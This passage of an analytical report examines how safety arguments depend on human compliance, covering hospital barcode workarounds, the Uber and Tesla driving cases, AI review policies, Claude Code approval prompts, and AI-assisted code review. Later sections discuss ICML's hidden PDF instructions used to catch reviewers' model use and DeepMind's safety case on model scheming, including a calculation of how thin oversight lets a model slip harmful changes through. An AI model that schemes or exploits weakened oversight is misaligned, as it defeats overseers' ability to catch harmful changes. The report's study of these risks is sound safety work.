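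In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff used these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses giving medicines, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail. They also examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 doses.

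Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround. In some, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In others, they did steps in the wrong order, such as recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. Staff also added steps that defeated the check, such as scanning a copy of a patient's barcode away from the bedside. The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, most of which could lead to several types.

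Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. The table gives some of the recorded reasons, and some overrides count under more than one.

| Recorded reason | Patient overrides (out of 6,035) | Medicine overrides (out of 31,772) |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 3,631 | 5,062 |
| Flat battery, or broken or missing equipment | 1,334 | 575 |
| Scan failed, with no cause given | 318 | 24,620 |
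| Scanning didn't fit the situation, as with a patient in isolation | 703 | 259 |
| Scanning was slower or harder than another method | 12 | 35 |

On this evidence, nurses hardly ever overrode the check to save effort. Most patient overrides were caused by something the nurse couldn't fix at the bedside, such as a chewed wristband or a flat battery. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered them.

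The records probably understate how often people were saving effort, though. Nurses wrote the reasons themselves, and "won't scan" is easier to admit than "too slow". More than three-quarters of the medicine overrides have a similarly vague reason. The most effective ways of saving effort also leave no override. If a nurse scans a copy of the wristband in the corridor, the software records a successful check, much as the pump firm's log shows approvals for unread changes. The 10.3% figure is therefore not the rate of workarounds, and Koppel and colleagues caution that the override data don't show how frequent workarounds were.

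A hospital can separate the two kinds of workaround by asking whether the nurse could have followed the procedure with the equipment available. If the scanner was dead, the nurse could not have, and the hospital needs to supply batteries. If the scanner worked but the nurse carried several patients' medicines on one tray to avoid extra trips, the hospital has to make the proper method quicker or give nurses a stronger reason to use it. Some cases fall in between, such as when computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, which Koppel and colleagues describe, and a nurse could follow the procedure only with extra walking.

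People who get used to working around faulty equipment may also continue after it is fixed, as Reason found with other rules that people first broke out of necessity. A nurse who learns to manage without scanning during a week of flat batteries could easily carry on that way after new ones arrive.

The scanners still prevented mistakes. Over one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, or nearly 4 for every 1,000 scans, apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for instance by fetching a different medicine. A device that users can bypass can therefore be well worth having, as long as the safety argument doesn't assume that nobody bypasses it. Problems with barcode checks continued after those early systems, and Patient Safety Solutions (2021) describes a more recent observational study that found them still widespread.

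### Why drivers stop watching

Level 2 driver-assistance systems can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver still has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

Drivers who have to watch the road lose much of what they wanted from a driver-assistance system. Suppose a commuter would pay 5 dollars a trip to be able to read messages on the way to work. If the commuter watches the road as carefully as before, the system saves some effort with the wheel and pedals but provides none of that 5 dollars of value. A commuter who looks away gets that value on every trip, and on nearly all trips nothing goes wrong. As the system improves, looking away seems safer and watching seems more pointless. Paying people to check a reliable AI system presents a similar difficulty.

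The motive explains only part of this, because people also lose concentration without deciding to. Someone with nothing to do for half an hour may stop paying attention despite trying hard to concentrate. In HSE's terms, that is an error, whereas picking up a phone is a violation. A warning sound may be enough to regain the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered, but a driver using a phone can respond to the warning and then return to the phone.

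### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and intervene, and she had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

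NTSB found that the operator was looking down towards her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console when the trip began. She looked up about 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 miles an hour. The board gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing causes.

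Uber had left the operator with little help. According to the board's preliminary findings, reported by Fortune (2018), Uber's system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". It also had not designed its system to alert the operator. Like the machine operators in Germany, the company had disabled a safety device that interfered with its work. Uber had a better excuse than most of them, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. But without the automatic braking, the safety of each test drive depended more on one person watching the road.

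Press reports in 2018 said that Uber had also cut the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one some months earlier. A second person might have noticed the first looking down and said something. Two bored people can distract each other, but having someone else in the car would have made looking away more awkward. If Uber's safety argument had assumed that an operator would keep watching the road, the staffing cut would have been a reason to re-examine that assumption, even though the rule stayed the same.

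Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the board should not have named the operator as the probable cause, because 72 routine runs of the test route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. She put her phone within view at the start, however, which suggests that loss of vigilance was not the whole explanation. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether Uber could rely on her attention. If almost anyone would have stopped watching after that many uneventful runs, the premise that the operator would keep watching was false for almost anyone Uber might have hired.

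### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that responds to traffic. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 system, and the car warns drivers who seem not to be paying attention. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 of them for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or unclear evidence.

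NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in 5 seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

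The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention. The monitoring included warnings to keep hands on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at something else. Meeting the criteria therefore did not guarantee that a driver was watching the road, and a high rate of compliance with the monitor would have been inadequate evidence for a safety argument that assumed it did.

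NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other makers and called Tesla an outlier, with a "weak driver engagement system" and permissive operation. Autopilot's steering switched off if a driver steered by hand, whereas other systems paused and then resumed by themselves. The design failed to make drivers watch the road, and it also made steering more trouble than sitting back, because a driver who steered had to keep turning the system back on.

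These findings show that drivers could satisfy the monitor and still fail to respond to hazards they had several seconds to see. They don't establish how often cars using Autopilot crash compared with other cars, because Tesla receives crash data mostly when airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA also chose these crashes because something had gone wrong, so this sample can't show how many attentive drivers took over in time.

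In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes, all of which concerned the way drivers use the system. Tesla enlarged the warning text, moved it higher on the screen in some models, and monitored drivers more strictly just after they switch Autopilot on and near traffic controls away from motorways. It also introduced a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. It added an optional setting under which accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises what has happened.

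The suspension gives drivers a reason to respond because it takes away a feature they bought. In Becker's terms, it raises the penalty $F$, but it does nothing about drivers whose inattention the monitor fails to detect. The optional setting is even weaker, because on cars already on the road it was off by default and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Drivers who saw no need for it would probably never turn it on.

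NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent part. On the same day it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the updated software. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA asked Tesla how far the updated cars had driven, which one would need to know before concluding from the 20 crashes that the recall had failed.

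Tesla had installed the new software on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). An assurance case would also need evidence that drivers now watch the road, such as a comparison of how quickly they respond to hazards before and after the update.

### Enforcing, reminding and removing the motive

A device can enforce a rule, remind people of it, or remove their reason to break it. Many devices do some of each, but an assurance case needs different evidence for each effect.

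| | Enforces the rule | Reminds people of it | Removes the reason to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | A switch stops the machine when the door opens | A warning sign on the door | A safe setting-up mode with a clear view of the tool |
| Hospital | A cabinet stays locked until the nurse scans the wristband | An alert that the nurse can override | A small scanner that works first time |
| Car | The car suspends the system after repeated inattention | A warning to hold the wheel | A system that needs nobody to watch it |
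| Pump firm | The software blocks merges without an approval | A message asks whether the engineer has read the change | Changes so short and clear that reading them takes almost no time |

An enforcing device protects people only while it stays in place, and only against the act it blocks. An approval prompt in an AI coding tool, like the pump firm's merge lock, requires a click but doesn't ensure that anyone reads what they are approving. The assurance case therefore needs evidence that people leave the device alone and that it blocks the dangerous act. Announced inspections are poor evidence that people leave it alone. According to the German survey, people could quickly restore more than 90% of the defeated devices, so a factory could have every guard working by the time an inspector arrived.

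A safety argument that adds a reminder still depends almost as much on people choosing to comply. The reminder can help a nurse who forgot to scan or a driver whose mind wandered, because they already wanted to follow the rule, but it does little to change the behavior of someone who has decided the rule isn't worth the trouble. People who often hear the same reminder when nothing is wrong may also start dismissing it automatically. A firm that responds to violations by adding a reminder has probably chosen the wrong remedy.

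The most thorough solution is to remove the motive for bypassing a device, because the safety argument then no longer depends on people following a rule that slows their work. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from Germany's commission on safety standards, recommends this for machinery and says designers should pay more attention to what users need to do. DGUV lists a matrix for assessing the incentive to bypass a device, and the international standard ISO 14119 includes a similar method. However, the designer has to know the tasks well. A safe mode for setting up doesn't help an operator who needs to clear a jam, and in the later German survey people named clearing faults as the occasion for tampering more often than any other task.

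Making a device harder to defeat raises $b$, the effort of defeating it, in the inequality above, but leaves $h$, the hindrance on each job, unchanged. If the guard adds 2 minutes to each job and a new lock raises the time needed to defeat it from 12 minutes to 2 hours, the operator recovers that time after 60 jobs instead of 6. On a busy machine that might take only a few days. If the designer instead cuts the hindrance to 5 seconds, the operator needs 144 jobs to recover even the original 12 minutes, and most people would probably not bother. Making the device harder to defeat also doesn't help where operators can't do the job at all with it working, because the firm then has to choose between tampering and stopping production.

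Sometimes designers can't remove the hindrance because it is the safeguard. Watching the road takes a driver's attention, whatever display the car has. A carmaker can remove the need to watch only by building a system that is safe without the driver's help. Its assurance case would then no longer depend on drivers paying attention, but it would have to show that the system can handle everything the driver was there to catch.

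## Rules on using AI at work: bans, approval prompts and human review

People adopt AI tools mostly to save labour, and the rules on using those tools reduce that saving. Suppose an engineer at the pump firm takes 60 minutes to write a change by hand and a colleague takes 20 minutes to read it. If they skip the reading, each change takes 60 minutes instead of 80, and the team gets a third more done. If an AI model then cuts the writing to 5 minutes, the reading takes up 20 of the remaining 25 minutes, and skipping it lets the team get five times as much done.

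Some organisations avoid this problem by banning AI tools for certain work, and so give up all of the saving. Others allow the tools but require a person to approve each action or review the finished product.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to review one another's papers. For its 2026 conference, it offered two policies on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Policy A banned reviewers from using them. Policy B let reviewers use them to help understand a paper and polish the wording of a review. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

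The organisers then tested whether reviewers were keeping to the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that they hid instructions in the PDF of every paper, where a human reader wouldn't see them. The instructions told any language model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model. Someone also checked each flagged review by hand, in case an honest reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

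The organisers found that 506 reviewers under the ban had used a model in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose authors had nominated one of these people as a reviewer. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the violation rate was higher, because that total includes reviews by people under Policy B, who were allowed to use a model. The method also works mainly on reviewers who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted in its answer. Some models ignored the hidden instructions, and reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's text. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", so their count is a lower bound.

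ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the policy could have their own papers rejected. In Becker's terms, the penalty $F$ was large, so these 506 reviewers must have either thought the chance of detection $\pi$ was tiny or not thought about it.

Their earlier agreement may also have meant less than it seems. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could require Policy A for their own paper, but any reviewer who was an author on such a paper also had to be willing to follow the ban. Researchers who wanted reviewers not to use LLMs therefore had to agree to the same rule, whether or not they meant to follow it. An employee who accepts an AI policy in order to start a job is in a similar position, so their signature is weak evidence that they will comply.

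### Requests, obstacles and admissions

A 2023 experiment compared asking crowd workers not to use AI with making AI harder for them to use. Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay and can earn more by finishing faster. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) had already estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising research abstracts.

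The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), randomly split 720 workers on another platform into nine groups. Some workers saw a direct request not to use a language model, some saw an indirect request to write in their own words, and some saw neither. As an obstacle, the researchers also showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table shows a classifier's estimate of the share of workers in each group who used a language model.

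| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request alone lowered the estimated share of workers who used a model by less than 4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 80 people. A direct request combined with an obstacle nearly halved the share, but about one worker in six still used a model.

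The request seems to have had a larger effect on what people admitted. Among workers who faced no obstacle, 15.8% of those who saw no request later said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 3.0% of those who saw the direct request. Among workers who couldn't copy and paste, however, more admitted it after the direct request than without one. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who had most clearly used a model admitted it. If an employer bans AI and then asks staff whether they use it, the answers may mostly reflect whether staff know about the ban.

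Preventing AI use also had drawbacks. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI wrote summaries that kept less of the essential information. Disabling copy and paste removed a clue that the researchers could have used to catch people using AI. The percentages are mostly of historical interest, since workers can now give a model a screenshot instead of copying the text.

Employee surveys also suggest that violations are common. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the university ran with the accounting firm KPMG from late 2024. More than 32,000 were workers, almost half of whom admitted using AI inappropriately at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. In the country reports from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 44% in Australia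 and 56% in China reported breaching policies and guidelines. In Australia, 57% also said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy.

People may hide violations, so these figures could be too low. But the 44% figure doesn't imply a compliance rate of 56%, because someone who broke a policy once counts the same as someone who breaks it every day, and some employers' policies forbid much more than others. The gap between Australia and China could reflect differences in policies or in how willing people are to admit breaking them.

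### Approving each action

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Some of these commands could delete files or publish private data. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for the user's approval before most such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

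The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click through without thinking, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 10 are dangerous, 20 are unhelpful, and 970 are fine. A careful user rejects the 30 dangerous or unhelpful requests and approves 97%. A careless user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous requests on average.

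Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which is evidence that they are willing to say no. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a command that lists the files in a folder, so a careful user would probably reject more plans than commands.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

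The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Their attention seems to have declined, as hand-washing did over a long hospital shift. Part of the drop may also be because people who click through quickly would probably reach their fiftieth request sooner and so be over-represented in the later results.

The 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. The testers weren't using their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a change to a product it sells. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half, far too many for a safety argument that assumes a person will stop each one.

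Having people approve actions as well as running the automatic check would have added little in this study. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If the testers had caught the missed commands at the same rate as commands overall, they would have caught about 16. The two barriers at Tokaimura were also weaker than they looked because they were not independent, though here the likely reason is that the same commands were easy for both the testers and the check to recognise.

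### Switching the prompts off

Users can also turn the approval requests off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A developer can permanently turn off a request in seconds, while German machine operators needed about 12 minutes to defeat a machine guard.

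Whether turning off approval prompts is a violation depends on who relies on the safeguard. A hobbyist who turns them off on a personal project breaks no rule. But if a firm's assurance case says that a person approves every command, turning them off once makes that claim false for every later session, without anyone having to decide again to break the rule.

Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step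 in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Watching an agent and interrupting it may well be a better use of a person's time than approving each action. However, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons concern safety. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. If a firm's engineers move from approving to watching, its safety argument depends on a new assumption, that someone watching will notice a dangerous action in time to stop it.

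In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This replaces a rule with something closer to an engineered control, since the check doesn't depend on a person staying alert and most users don't have to do anything to keep it on. However, in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what a user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Safety therefore still depends on human attention where a mistake would be worst, and people may have lost the habit of checking carefully.

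### Human review under a target to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

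By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and AI tools had written around 90% of them. He and his colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of changes. The total more than tripled, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew by half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Most of the other human reviews were approvals without comment. AI tools automatically reviewed 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

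The percentages don't account for the growth in volume, so the table combines the two to show roughly what became of every 100 changes the company used to make.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved the change without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

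Together, the reviewers reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on more of them, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. A manager who saw only the reviewers' activity would think oversight had increased.

There is also little sign that reviewers took less care with AI-written changes than with others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those with an AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to decision. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so it is no better a measure of carelessness than the 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

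The 68% is not a compliance rate, because He and colleagues don't report a rule that a person must review every change. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so many of the changes that no person reviewed may have followed company policy. If the pump firm did the same, its premise that an engineer reads every change would be false for about a third of its changes, even if no engineer had broken a rule.

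The company's target resembles the bonus in Holmström and Milgrom's model, since it counted merged changes but not how carefully anyone read them.

### Did review hold up because reverts stayed flat?

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so reverts would probably have risen if weaker review had let through a lot of bad code. The share of proposed changes that the company merged also gradually fell, from 91% to 85%, so it wasn't approving everything.

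Flat reverts are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret them, but they don't show that human reviewers were still catching faults. AI reviewers may have been catching them instead. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, in which case reviewing a smaller share of the changes would make little difference. More faults may also have gone unnoticed because fewer people were reading the code.

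The total amount of trouble can also rise while its share stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that at the usage levels of April 2026, AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4, total changes by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. The company's data can't show whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reassuringly, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, although this test couldn't check whether the fix concerned the same code.

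The larger problem for a safety argument is that most reverts are for common, minor faults. By the pump firm's earlier figures, a dangerous fault reaches hospitals in 1 of every 100,000 changes that engineers read and 1 of every 10,000 that they don't. Out of 100,000 changes, about 1 dangerous fault gets through if engineers read them all, and about 4 if they leave a third unread. Suppose the firm also reverts 2% of its changes, or about 2,000, for everyday reasons. Even if it found and reverted every dangerous fault as well, its reverts would rise only from about 2,001 to 2,004, and nobody could tell from the revert rate that the risk to patients had quadrupled.

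He and colleagues studied one company, which did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer projects. They think its gains in output are probably an upper bound for the industry. It is harder to say whether review suffers as much elsewhere. Other companies may have less AI-written code to review, but if their budgets are tighter, they may also have fewer people to review it.

### What engineers say about their reviews

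In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The engineering publication LeadDev released the survey in November 2026, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. The finding is a little more believable because it doesn't obviously help CodeRabbit sell its product.

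The company in He and colleagues' study left 32% of its changes unreviewed, but it could have truthfully said that people review most of them. An answer of "most or all" is therefore much too weak to support a claim in an assurance case that people review "every change".

Many people reviewed AI-generated code without fully understanding it. Of those surveyed, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing such code and applied them consistently. Without a standard, nobody can say whether a two-minute glance breaks a rule requiring review. Just 22% said their organisation tracked defects that reached customers, so most of these firms would struggle to tell whether their reviews worked.

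CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his firm's low-risk changes go out with no human review. The firm tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and an engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip reviews until their record improves. Reviewers therefore have much less to read, and less to gain by not reading it. The safety argument then depends on engineers being honest about which changes are risky, even though they avoid a wait by calling a change low-risk.

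### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon added human review after its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. A Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, says that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need approval from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a briefing document described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

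Amazon's public statements were milder. It told the Financial Times that the meeting was "part of normal business" and attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", as Fortune (2026) reported. Press reports also linked AI coding tools to two earlier outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon replied that one was a minor event caused by misconfigured access controls, which could happen with any developer tool, and that the other did not affect AWS. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. It is hard to judge how much AI contributed because the only evidence is press accounts of internal documents and statements from a company defending its product.

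Requiring a senior engineer's signature is an administrative control, and it adds work for people who are already in short supply. By April 2026, the developers in He and colleagues' study were producing about 2.5 changes per working day. If a senior engineer signs for eight such developers and reads each change for 12 minutes, the reading takes four hours a day. Amazon may have more senior engineers per team or smaller changes, but reviewing would still take time from their other work.

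The rule also applies only to changes that somebody has identified as AI-assisted. Unless software records AI use automatically, a junior engineer in a hurry can avoid the wait by not mentioning the tool, much as crowd workers kept quiet about ChatGPT. Applying the rule to every change would remove that temptation, but it would give the senior engineers more to read. Amazon hasn't published figures on how long its reviewers spend or what they catch, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule has made its systems more reliable.

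### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. With some exceptions, when some systems identify a person remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

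Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These rules address some of the problems described above. An overseer with real authority is less likely to give way to a manager who wants a faster decision, and an employer that provides proper support can't leave one person with ten hours of checking in an eight-hour day. But neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors the overseer has to catch. A trained overseer with full authority to reject the system's recommendations might still approve all of them. Having two people confirm a face match helps less if each assumes the other has looked carefully.

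These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, so there is no record yet of how well organisations comply. The pump firm's coding tool would probably not count as high-risk, because it helps engineers write the pump's software and isn't part of the pump. In that case, the AI Act would not oblige the firm's engineers to read what the tool writes.

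## Safety cases for AI that assume people will keep overseeing it

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them internally, to write code, run experiments and check the work of other models. Some have published arguments that this is safe. The arguments are mostly about the models, but they also depend on employees continuing to oversee the models, which takes time the companies hoped to save.

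### An inability argument that depends on oversight

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It deals with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the safety case as an argument with two parts. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness here means knowing facts about its own circumstances, such as how staff monitor it, and being able to use them. The second part is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly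 on tests of them.

An argument about what a model can't do can still depend on people's compliance. A model doesn't become more capable when its overseers are busy, but the stealth it needs depends on how carefully they are watching. DeepMind explained why a model would need so much stealth by comparing it to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, and that an AI system under comparable oversight would have to be just as skilled.

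Suppose a model can slip a harmful change past an attentive reader 1 time in 50. If engineers read every change, 2% of its attempts succeed. If they read only a tenth of the changes, chosen at random, about 90% succeed:

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.902$$

The model has learned nothing new, and its test results still stand, but it no longer needs much stealth.

DeepMind noted in its own list of possible defeaters that oversight of AI systems might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if the systems submit large volumes of code for review. It also noted that economic incentives might lead a developer to use weaker oversight. According to the external review, DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future.

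### What the outside reviewers found

Six people did the review, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then made its own list of ways an AI model inside the company could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

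In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The paper also didn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they have to act or who can shut the model down. Without these details, nobody can tell when default oversight has fallen below the level the safety case depends on.

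The reviewers looked for past cases in which ordinary oversight had failed. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over 460 million dollars. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases show that a single bad change can get through ordinary controls and do enormous damage, but neither involved a skilled saboteur, so they can't show how much stealth one would need. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss fell below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm.

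*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also presents three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't establish its conclusion. One concerns human oversight. Incentives favour weakening it, the capacity to review probably won't grow as fast as the AI system's output, and people trust the system more over time. The system may also write some of the software that people later use to monitor it.

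Another counter-case is that DeepMind acknowledged economic incentives as a defeater but offered no organisational commitment or governance structure to answer it. For example, it named nobody with the authority to veto a cut in oversight. A developer can accept an unanswered defeater as a residual risk, but the reviewers found no estimate of how large this risk was and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

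They suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms. If the mechanisms aren't in place, the safety case doesn't apply. This would make the premise much easier to check. However, the safety case would still have to assume that somebody would notice when a mechanism had lapsed and then take the model out of use, even though doing so could reduce the company's output far more than the oversight did.

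The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Nothing they found shows that oversight at DeepMind was weak. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and its possible defeaters. At a company that publishes less, an outsider would have found it harder to notice that the argument depended on oversight.

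### RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000

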